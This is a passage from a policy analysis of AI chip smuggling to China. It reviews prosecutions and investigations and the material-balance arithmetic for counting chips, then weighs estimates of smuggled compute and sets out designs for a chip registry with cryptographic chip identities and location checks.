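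A count is also of little use unless it is compared with the right total. Even at $500,000 each, roughly twice what another defendant allegedly paid for servers with H100 chips, 2,107 servers would account for only about $1.05 billion of Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases. The gap may be innocent, since Company-1 may have bought some servers after the audit or kept others elsewhere. To check, the auditors needed to ask for a full material balance, but the public accounts of the audit include only a count.

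The storage itself needed explaining, because AI chips lose value as newer models appear and a customer would not normally buy hundreds of millions of dollars of servers to leave them in boxes. A customer whose data centre isn't finished might have to store them, but it could show the auditors the building site and its power contract.

In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, senators argued that if Nvidia could not stop customers outside China from diverting chips there, it could hardly police what buyers inside China did with chips it shipped to them directly. This seems right about end use, which Nvidia would find even harder to observe than location. But it is a little harsh on Nvidia in this case, because Company-1 bought from Supermicro, whose own staff allegedly deceived its auditors.

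### Orders that suppliers reported

Suppliers raised the alarm in a case against three people named Zheng, Kelly and English. The Daily Signal summarises the criminal complaint, which alleges that they began conspiring in May 2023 to send servers to China through Thailand. They allegedly tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million and named Thai companies as the buyers. About 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. By February 2024 the purchases seemed to have fallen through.

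According to the complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal investigators. Prosecutors say a member of Supermicro's board was taking part in another scheme at about the same time. The failed order still left evidence of what the buyer wanted, as with the bacterial strains that Iraq tried to buy. The Daily Signal does not report what made the two companies suspicious, though other sellers could use that information.

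A supplier may also have started the case against Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he and others sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. They allegedly gave US manufacturers false documents about the final destination. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. Sales to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence then, so the export papers would have looked normal. Dennis (2026) reports in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that $176 million moved by wire.

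Lui has pleaded not guilty. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* links him to 2CRSi, a French-owned server maker that listed another of his companies as an authorised partner. In November 2026, 2CRSi told shareholders that federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had subpoenaed it about a customer it had reported to the authorities. Prosecutors in the same city are handling Lui's case.

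If the customer was Lui, a seller's report probably contributed to the case. But 2CRSi has an interest in saying it came forward, and it may have made the report only after selling the servers. An inspectorate would want to know the report's date as well as its contents.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. They have announced a criminal investigation but no charges, and the company denies breaking the law.

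The Megaspeed inquiry has followed the supplier-side method more closely than any of the prosecutions. It began when the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments described in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The request had to cover indirect sales because Nvidia's chips often reach a customer inside another company's servers.

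Officials also visited Megaspeed in 2025 for an end-use check and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, summarising New York Times reporting, says Commerce paused its own work at the Justice Department's request after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators. Some officials thought the handover might have delayed efforts to stop further shipments. The report did not establish that Nvidia improperly influenced the decision, and Commerce says it followed the rules.

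Published figures for Megaspeed's purchases differ widely. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites Bloomberg's figure of at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware imported between 2023 and November 2025. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* puts the purchases at up to $13 billion. Both could be correct, but a material balance cannot reveal much about missing servers when the purchase figures are more than $8 billion apart.

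The size of such a purchase would also be a poor test of the company's story. Megaspeed was legally building data centres for Chinese customers, including Alibaba, and such customers can use a great many chips. Nobody can work out the most a cloud company could need, as UNSCOM did for Iraq's hospitals, without seeing the company's contracts and power supply.

Megaspeed says that inspections by Nvidia and by the American and Malaysian authorities found no evidence that anyone had moved chips illegally, and Nvidia says its own inquiry in 2025 disproved the claims, according to RedState's *Commerce Paused Its Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026). The inspections are good evidence that the chips were there on the day if the inspectors saw the servers running and read the chips' identities, but weak evidence if they only counted boxes, as the Supermicro audit showed. Nobody has publicly accused Megaspeed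 of staging anything.

On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, so they now need licences that it will presumably refuse. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the move followed criticism from lawmakers and administration officials. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) had raised the purchases with the Commerce Secretary thirteen months earlier. Commerce cited the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users, which is much easier to show than the diversion of a particular server.

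### American buyers with Chinese owners

An accurate invoice can also fail to show who ultimately controls the chips. CBS News examined two Californian companies with Chinese owners, RiCloud AI and Aivres, that have bought Nvidia's most advanced chips. The US government has not accused RiCloud AI of wrongdoing, and Aivres is not on the government's blacklist. Nvidia's sales to companies in California are domestic, so they may well be lawful. Whether a company needs a licence to later export the chips depends on where they go and who controls the recipient.

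RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, belongs to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. It became an Nvidia partner within about ten weeks of its incorporation. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips, for $120 million, to a Taiwanese company mainly known for selling whisky.

That customer, Agencia Comercial Spirits, had a net income of $609,000 in 2025 and has since committed between $488 million and $598 million to AI data centres, at least 800 times that income. A seller should ask where the money is coming from. But companies do change business and raise money from investors, and Agencia said its move was part of a review of opportunities outside whisky.

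Aivres, a server maker, had the same name as its Chinese parent, Inspur, but changed it after the US government blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. According to a New York Times analysis of trade records cited by CBS News, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced equipment to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The equipment went to Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, Aolani, both of which provided cloud services to Chinese firms.

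C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates smuggling from public data, examined ownership filings for CBS News, and the Times used trade records. Neither needed an informant or a raid. Such research can establish who owns the buyer and where it sends the servers, but not what a Chinese customer does with them over the internet.

Nvidia used to report sales by the customer's billing address. In November 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters. This change alone added $7.9 billion to the 2024 sales it attributed to Chinese companies. An inspector comparing countries' purchases would need to know which definition each seller was using.

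### What exposed the schemes

| Case | Alleged goods | Stated buyer or destination | Alleged real buyer | False record | What exposed it | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips sent; ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips stopped | Janford; Malaysia and Thailand on the route | Unnamed, in China | Contracts, stated destination | Not disclosed | Four people charged |
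| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | Customers in the US, Taiwan or Thailand | Hong Kong logistics company, for some chips | Labels, export filings | Tip from an unidentified source, then an undercover agent and an employee | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong charged |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | Company-1, in Southeast Asia | Unnamed, in China; Alibaba denies reports that it was the buyer | End-user papers, server labels | First lead not disclosed; cameras filmed the label swap | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
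| Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 servers ordered, about $170 million | Thai companies | Unnamed, in China | Names of purchasers | Reports by Nvidia and Supermicro | Three people charged |
| Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Unnamed, in China | Papers given to manufacturers | Possibly a report by 2CRSi | Pleaded not guilty |
| Megaspeed | Purchases of $4.6 billion to $13 billion; no diversion established | Megaspeed | None established | None established | Commerce's monitoring | Under investigation; on the Entity List |
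| RiCloud AI and Aivres | 300 servers leased out by RiCloud; $5.6 billion exported by Aivres | The companies themselves | None alleged | None alleged | Company filings and trade records | No charges |

These values should not be added together. Dennis's figures for four of the prosecutions total about $974 million, but that total combines the value of diverted servers and attempted exports with, for Janford, the money the defendants received.

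Of the five prosecutions, only the one against Zheng, Kelly and English clearly involved a tip from suppliers, though Lui's may have too. Operation Gatekeeper's breakthrough came from the tip about the warehouse. The informant may have been someone at the logistics company, whose representative spoke to agents the same month, and that tip would then also have come from the supply side. Prosecutors have not disclosed the first lead in the Janford or Supermicro cases. A former law enforcement official told CBS News that the Supermicro case began with the Commerce Department's export enforcement officers, before the FBI was involved.

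Where investigators have explained their work, records were more useful for proving a scheme than for discovering it. Fox used shipping papers to connect Hsu's purchases to China once agents knew which warehouse to visit, and used bank transfers to connect the money to China. None of the five cases is known to have started with an official finding a discrepancy between sellers' records and customs data. The Megaspeed inquiry may have started that way, but the joint statement does not explain what the monitoring involved.

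Five cases are too few to show which method works best, and they are not a fair sample of smuggling. A scheme with consistent paperwork, a cooperative data centre and no employee who talked would probably not be among them. All five also involved American suppliers, so agents had companies to subpoena and often warehouses to visit. When a server goes from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia, American agents have fewer witnesses and powers.

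Some suspected schemes may not have been prosecuted because officials stopped pursuing them. Four unnamed people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips had nearly stopped in 2025. One put the number at 50 or 60. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the allegations of interference completely false. If the sources are right, investigators had found many more suspicious buyers than were prosecuted, although some of those buyers may have been innocent.

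The published cases may also understate the role of informants, because prosecutors often have reasons to protect them. The cases leave out honest customers whom Nvidia and the server makers mistakenly reported, so they cannot show how reliable the suppliers' suspicions are.

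## Can AI chips be counted the way weapons materials are?

An inspectorate looking for hidden AI chips could compare the number a country has acquired with the number it can show, rather than trace particular servers to particular buyers as prosecutors do. Nuclear inspectors draw up this kind of material balance for uranium, and UNSCOM drew one up for Iraq's missiles. AI chips suit the method better than uranium in one respect, because each chip is a separate object with a serial number. But no inspectorate knows how many chips any large country started with, and a country that makes its own can add to its stock without a foreign seller.

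### The balance and its error

For any country and period, the formula is:

Unaccounted-for quantity = opening stock + acquisitions − holdings − exports − scrap − losses

Acquisitions include imported and domestically made chips, and holdings include chips in storage or on their way to a data centre. Suppliers' records can show how many chips were imported, but the figures to be subtracted from acquisitions come mostly from the buyer's declaration.

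A hypothetical country starts with no AI chips and makes none. Suppliers' records show 1,000,000 chips shipped to it. It declares 925,000 installed, 20,000 in transit or storage and 5,000 scrapped, with no exports or losses. That leaves 50,000 unaccounted for.

Both totals contain errors. Suppose the typical error, or standard deviation, is 10,000 chips in the suppliers' total and 15,000 in the country's. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of 10,000² + 15,000², or about 18,000. The gap of 50,000 is about 2.8 standard deviations. If the country were honest and the errors followed a bell curve, a shortfall at least that large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

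The gap gives the inspector a good reason to ask questions, but it does not show whether anyone hid the chips. The calculation also covers only random errors. If one supplier reported orders instead of deliveries, its figure could be 50,000 too high even though no chips were missing.

Such mistakes can be large. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the world's stock of AI chips from public data. It measures the stock in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That error was larger than the amount an inspector would be looking for, since Epoch's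 median estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

Even without such slips, the hypothetical balance is too imprecise to catch a country that cheats carefully. Suppose inspectors investigate only gaps above about 30,000 chips, so that random errors lead them to investigate an honest country about 5% of the time. They would have roughly an even chance of detecting a country that hid 30,000 chips, and a 95% chance only if it hid about 59,000.

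Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of compute that involve thousands of chips. To detect 5,000 hidden chips with the same confidence, inspectors would have to cut the combined error to about 1,500 chips, or 0.15% of those shipped. Trade statistics are nowhere near that accurate. Lists of serial numbers might be, since inspectors could match individual chips instead of subtracting one estimated total from another.

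The chip counts for Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation in the United States, do not balance. According to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports, so small counting errors can't explain it.

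Nvidia may have missed some chips because it counted before the last deliveries arrived or did not see every storeroom. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports, citing the New York Times, that an American official who visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Boxed chips can be counted as stored, provided someone opens the boxes to check. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

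### Checking a sample of the declared chips

The hypothetical country could make its accounts balance by falsely declaring 975,000 installed chips instead of 925,000. About 5% of the declared chips would then be missing, which inspectors could discover by asking to see a sample.

If 5% of the chips on a list are missing, a chip drawn at random from it has a 95% chance of being present. The chance that 59 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.95^59, or about 5%, so checking 59 gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Checking 59 is enough whether the list has ten thousand chips or ten million.

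Inspectors would need to check 299 chips if only 1% were absent, and about 580 to detect that 5,000 of 975,000 chips were absent, which is still manageable. But if all 59 chips in the smaller sample are present, inspectors can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 5% are absent. On a list of 975,000, tens of thousands could still be absent.

Inspectors also have to draw the chips they check from the whole list, which could mean travelling to dozens of sites to look at one or two chips in each. They would probably prefer to check many chips at a few sites. But if a country with 40 data centres lists all the absent chips at one of them, inspectors who visit ten at random will miss that one three times out of four, however many chips they check.

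The arithmetic assumes that nobody can fool the check, but dummy servers allegedly passed a much larger check in the Supermicro case. Tom's Hardware mentions other schemes in which smugglers removed the AI chips from servers after an inspection. An operator could also move the same servers from site to site ahead of the inspectors. Inspectors would need to confirm the identity of the chips themselves, ideally at several sites on the same day, which would be easier if the chips could transmit their identities remotely.

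One absent chip proves little, because it may be away for repair. Sampling can't find a chip that the country never declared, but it does stop the country from listing chips that aren't there, so any hidden chips count toward the unaccounted-for quantity.

### Whether the site could run them

Inspectors can apply the plausible-need test by checking a site's electricity supply, which BIS already tells sellers to look at. Nvidia rates its DGX H100 server, which has eight H100 chips, at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. At 10 kilowatts each, 2,000 servers need 20 megawatts, so a site with 5 megawatts can run at most a quarter of them.

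Newer servers draw more power. Nvidia rates the equivalent server with B200 chips at about 14 kilowatts, so the same site could run about 350 of them. An operator can also limit the power each chip draws, but this slows the chips down. Even at half power, 2,000 of the older servers would need 10 megawatts, so at least 1,000 of them could not be running at the site.

The inspector would need to see any generators as well as the contract with the electricity company. If the power still falls short of what the servers need, some of them are idle or somewhere else, and the inspector would then ask to see the idle ones. American officials reportedly noticed a similar mismatch at Megaspeed, whose imports were too large for the data centres it had disclosed.

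A sale of AI servers in Taiwan allegedly went ahead even though the buyer's site was inadequate for the order. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* relays a Digitimes account of the indictment. Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary required an on-site inspection for orders of eight or more of these servers. A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech ordered 130 and said it would install them in Taiwan. It reportedly leased data-centre space from another company, but presented a price quotation instead of the lease. In September 2025 inspectors found a working site without the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 servers, and nobody objected.

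Prosecutors allege that a Supermicro sales manager coached the buyer and that an Nvidia sales manager then told headquarters the inspection was complete. Both managers had a stake in the sale. The power test is inexpensive and its result is hard to dispute, but someone who does not gain from the order has to read it.

The count of servers in the same case adds up exactly. Of the 130 servers, 16 allegedly went straight to China, 50 through Indonesia and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. If an earlier report that Supermicro had helped to seize 50 refers to the same seizure, its figure would leave six missing. Investigators could account for every server because they had one order from one maker and the power to search the firms involved.

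### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody has drawn up a balance like this for China. Researchers have instead estimated the number of smuggled chips from known cases, plausible schemes and the black market.

The first serious attempt was *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It forecast that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of restricted chips that year. For 2025 it forecast 5,500, with a 95% range from 150 to 200,000, if buyers linked to China tried to smuggle on a large scale and nobody took new measures against them. The 2025 forecast is based on two hypothetical schemes. In one, shell companies in several countries place small orders with distributors, yielding about 1,500 chips. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts and order in bulk, yielding about 14,000. American officials now suspect Megaspeed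 of something similar to the second scheme.

Later estimates are much higher. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. CNAS (2025) gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000, and stressed that this was a range of possible outcomes, not a count. Smuggled chips would have made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

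Epoch's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed, and it uses two methods. The first estimates how many chips left legitimate channels. Epoch listed alleged diversions and missing chips from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

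This estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch's median for that share is 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its main text gives a range from 10% to 80%. Its median total implies roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents of known smuggling after the discounts. The true total would then be 1.3 million if only 10% comes to light, or about 160,000 if 80% does. No one has the data to say whether chip smuggling is easier or harder to detect than tax evasion.

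Epoch's other calculation starts from the black market inside China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

Epoch combined the two methods and estimated 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power. The rough agreement between the two methods gives the estimate some support, but the black-market calculation relies heavily on the CNAS model, so Epoch's estimate is not independent of CNAS's. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also started from the CNAS figure and projected it forward.

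| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | 2025, forecast in 2023 | 5,500 chips | 150 to 200,000 (95%) | Two imagined schemes |
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Extrapolation from known cases |
| ChinaTalk, as reported by Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million (90%) | CNAS figure projected forward |
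| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 466,000 chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90%) | Known diversions and black-market sales |

Epoch estimates 280,000 chips for 2025 alone. That is about fifty times the median that Grunewald and Aird forecast two years earlier, and above the top of their range. Their forecast assumed conditions that did not quite hold, but the error still shows how little anyone could infer from the few cases known in 2023.

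A newer allegation could raise the estimates again. In November 2026, The Information reported that one network had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China since 2023. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If the report is true, this network alone moved more chips than were moved in all the known cases on Epoch's list combined.

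The allegation also shows how easily an analyst could count the same servers twice. Mint reports that about $4.6 billion of chips came in through Megaspeed from 2023 to 2025, and another $2 billion through its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. But NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, citing trade data seen by the Financial Times, reports that Speedmatrix itself imported $4.6 billion between December 2024 and December 2025. Both reports may describe largely the same shipments under different names. If so, adding the two $4.6 billion figures would count most of them twice.

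Customs data offer a rough check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers would produce this gap if they misdescribed servers when exporting them from Malaysia but declared them correctly in China, which is plausible because the export is what breaks the rules. Epoch says only that the figures are "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling. Goods in transit can produce similar gaps, as the chemical inspectorate knows, and not every server contains AI chips.

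Very few smuggled chips appear by name in public records. C4ADS (2026) searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth a total of $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. In six months of Chinese government records, it found that universities and research institutes bought 56 chips. C4ADS thinks both figures are almost certainly too low. They are useful because each recorded shipment or purchase has a document that an inspector could show to the seller.

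### What breaks the account

The first error in an account of China's chips would be in the opening stock, the chips already there when the count begins. Until the United States introduced controls on AI chips in October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely. They could still buy weaker versions afterwards, and Epoch estimates that they bought nearly $18 billion worth of the H20 model before the United States restricted it in April 2025. Those chips are legal and may still be running.

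Leaving old chips out of the inspectors' ledger would help a country cheat. If it had 60,000 unrecorded old chips, it could hide 60,000 new ones and present the old ones in their place, and the count would still match the ledger.

Outsiders can estimate past sales only roughly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes dividing Nvidia's revenue from each type of chip by its estimated price, then checking the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million of the next generation by October 2025. The data start in 2022, and Epoch thinks they cover most of the existing stock. Scher and Thiergart propose data-centre inspections, which would measure the initial stock directly, although chips hidden before the first inspection would remain uncounted.

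The problem of old stock shrinks with time. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, chips more than three years old would provide only about 6% of all the computing power sold to date, though there could still be many thousands of them.

Chips made in China are a more lasting gap, because no foreign seller has an invoice for them. UNSCOM had the same problem with the missiles Iraq made itself. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That is a small addition to the world's supply but a larger one to China's, because China has received only about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, including from its own chips.

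For now, records of foreign memory sales can still show the maximum number of chips Huawei could have finished. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Once Chinese companies could make enough memory themselves, these records would no longer show that maximum, and inspectors would have to watch the factories.

Chips also differ greatly in speed. In Epoch's figures, a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an A100 as about 0.3. A company that declared 1,000 B200s but installed 1,000 A100s would pass a simple count with roughly an eighth of the declared computing power. The mix of chips also changes quickly without any cheating. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) that Broadcom shipped grew about 65%, while their total computing power doubled.

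Converting all chips to H100-equivalents helps with counting, but the unit leaves out memory and software, which ChinaTalk notes are critical to what a chip can do. Two stocks with the same total might therefore be useful for different things. The safest approach is to list chips by model and serial number, and convert them only when someone needs a total.

Such lists go out of date when owners resell their chips. Unless each new owner reports the purchase, the chip stays listed under a company that no longer has it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so five companies' records would cover most of it. An inspector would have much more trouble tracking the rest, some of which is held by the small cloud companies and resellers that appear in the smuggling cases.

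### Uranium, growth media and chips

Nuclear inspectors can count sealed fuel rods one by one, but they have to weigh and sample uranium that moves through a plant as powder, liquid or gas. Some of it sticks to the pipes, and every measurement has some error even when the operator is honest. Chips can be counted individually, like fuel rods, so their accounts have no such unavoidable error. A discrepancy means that a record or a chip is missing.

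Unlike growth media, which laboratories use up, AI chips remain after use, so an owner who claims to have scrapped 5,000 of them can keep the scrapped chips for inspectors to examine. An agreement could require this and treat any chip the owner can't show them as still in use.

Chips lose their importance much faster than plutonium. A hidden store of plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years, while 50,000 hidden chips make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year and will eventually fail, so an inspectorate could reasonably stop trying to resolve a ten-year-old gap in chip records. But it is harder to define a significant quantity of chips. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. No comparable number exists for AI chips, and better algorithms can reduce how many a dangerous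 model requires.

The greatest difference is that a country can misuse a chip without moving it. To make a bomb from uranium under inspection, a state generally has to remove it from its declared place, and the material balance is designed to detect that. A declared chip can be used for weather forecasts one day and a forbidden model the next without changing any count. Ownership records don't reliably show who is using a chip either, since most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

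Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, therefore propose a second balance, in hours of chip time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator can account for 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 equal about 970 chips running all month, and the inspector can judge whether that would be enough for a forbidden training run. Inspectors might check the declared hours by rerunning some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Neither side has such a data centre yet, and the chip supplier has no record of the hours.

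## What would a chip registry add?

A chip registry is a database that records each AI chip's identity, owner and location, and every transfer. No government is known to run one. BIS now collects monthly reports on exports to five countries, but the reports lack serial numbers, so BIS cannot use them to follow a chip from one owner to the next. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

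Two-sided notification compares the seller's and the buyer's reports of one sale. A registry would also connect that sale to the ones before and after it. Only the registered owner could sell a chip, and that owner would remain responsible for it until somebody else accepted it. An investigator who found a smuggled server could look up the last company to accept its chips, instead of searching the files of every reseller that had handled them.

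The idea of a chip registry came from research on AI treaties. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the models they train, for inspectors to examine later. This fails if a developer can train on chips the inspectors don't know about, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the chip supply chain. Baker (2023) drew on nuclear arms control to advise governments to build an incomplete verification system early, so that they could close the gaps quickly once they wanted to. Grunewald and Aird (2023) recommended a chip registry to counter smuggling, which gave export officers a reason to want one even without a treaty.

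### How a registry would work

A registry's designers have to decide which chips to cover. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, originally applied to the high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A lower threshold would cover more of the chips that developers could use, but would also create far more work. The security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia processors at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). About a quarter were RTX 4090s, which are gaming cards, so officials would have to track sales to households to register them.

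The chip's designer could make the first entry when the chip passes its final test, recording its model, serial number and the electronic identity stored inside it. The packaging company would separately report how many working chips it finished, so that the designer couldn't leave some out unnoticed. But the first entry can describe the chip correctly and still name the wrong owner. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A registry would have counted those chips correctly but listed them under the front companies' names.

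At each sale, the seller would report the serial numbers, the buyer, the delivery address and the end user, and the buyer would confirm receipt within a fixed time. Owners would also have to report leases, repairs, scrapping and moves to another site, since a chip can leave the country without being sold.

Someone then has to check the entries against each other. Software can do most of this, because each chip should have exactly one owner at a time. It would flag a sale by a company not listed as the chip's owner, a delivery that nobody has confirmed, and a site that has registered more servers than its power supply can run. Each flag would lead to questions, and to an inspection if the answers were poor. Inspectors should also visit some sites at random, because otherwise a buyer with consistent paperwork could expect never to be inspected.

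Even honest companies' records would trigger many flags. By October 2025 Nvidia had shipped about 7 million chips from two recent generations. If each chip changed hands four times, the registry would hold 28 million transfers. If one in a thousand contained a typing error, officials would have 28,000 discrepancies to resolve. With so few officers, BIS would have to settle nearly all of them by correspondence.

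### One chip, two resales

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan installs a registered chip in a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells the server to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, who sells it to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. At each step, someone could lie to divert the chip to China.

| False report | Rule that would catch it | How the lie could still succeed |
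|---|---|---|
| The designer never registers the chip | The packaging company reports its own count of finished chips | The two companies agree on a false count |
| The distributor hides the first resale | The registered owner must produce the chip on request | The distributor claims a theft, or closes down |
| The reseller names a data centre that ordered nothing | The buyer must confirm every delivery | A careless clerk confirms it |
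| The reseller says it scrapped the chip | Owners must hand in scrapped chips | The reseller hands in a different dead chip with a copied label |
| The data centre confirms the delivery, then sends the chip to China | None on paper, because the reports match; inspectors must check the chip itself | The data centre shows them a dummy |
| The data centre shows a dummy with a genuine label | Inspectors read the identity stored in the chip | Somebody has copied the chip's secret key |

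Paper rules are therefore enough as long as one party to each sale is honest. If the Supermicro allegations are true, neither party to those sales was honest, and a registry would have listed all the servers under Company-1's name. It would still have helped the auditors, because they would have known exactly how many servers to ask for and which serial numbers to expect.

### Tying an entry to a real chip

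The simplest link between a registry entry and a chip is a chain of custody, in which everyone who handles the chips signs for them by serial number and records any break in the crate's seal. If a crate leaves Singapore with 64 chips and arrives in Johor with 56, the signatures show who had it when eight went missing. These records are only as reliable as the people who sign them, and they don't cover the years a chip spends in a data centre after delivery.

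An inspector can visit and count chips, but also needs to know that each object in the rack is the chip listed in the register. A cryptographic identity can show this. During manufacture, the designer stores a secret number (the private key) in the chip and records a matching public key that anyone may see. The inspector sends the chip a new random number each time, so nobody can replay an old answer. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key, which doesn't reveal the private key. A dummy with a real chip's sticker would fail this check because it lacks the private key.

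Nvidia already uses this technique in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. According to Nvidia, software on the server collects measurements from each chip, signed using certificates stored on that chip. A remote service compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand, and a pass means that nobody has tampered with the chip's configuration.

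The signature identifies the chip that responded but not its location. Lava's 4,724 processors included 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, whose unique identifiers appeared on the exposed monitoring pages. If a registry had held those identifiers, BIS could have looked up the last owner of all 32 within minutes. But Lava warned that an internet address is not definitive evidence of location, since a company can route its traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. The finding did not establish that anyone had broken export rules.

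### Estimating location from signal delay

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that inspectors who announce themselves give a cheat time to move things. A remote check can happen at any moment. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) sorts location-verification methods into three groups: asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based. In asset-reported methods, the device reports its own position, as a phone does with satellite navigation, and the owner can feed it false signals. Topology-based methods infer the position from the network around the device, and a rerouted connection can produce a wrong result. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers delay-based methods the most promising.

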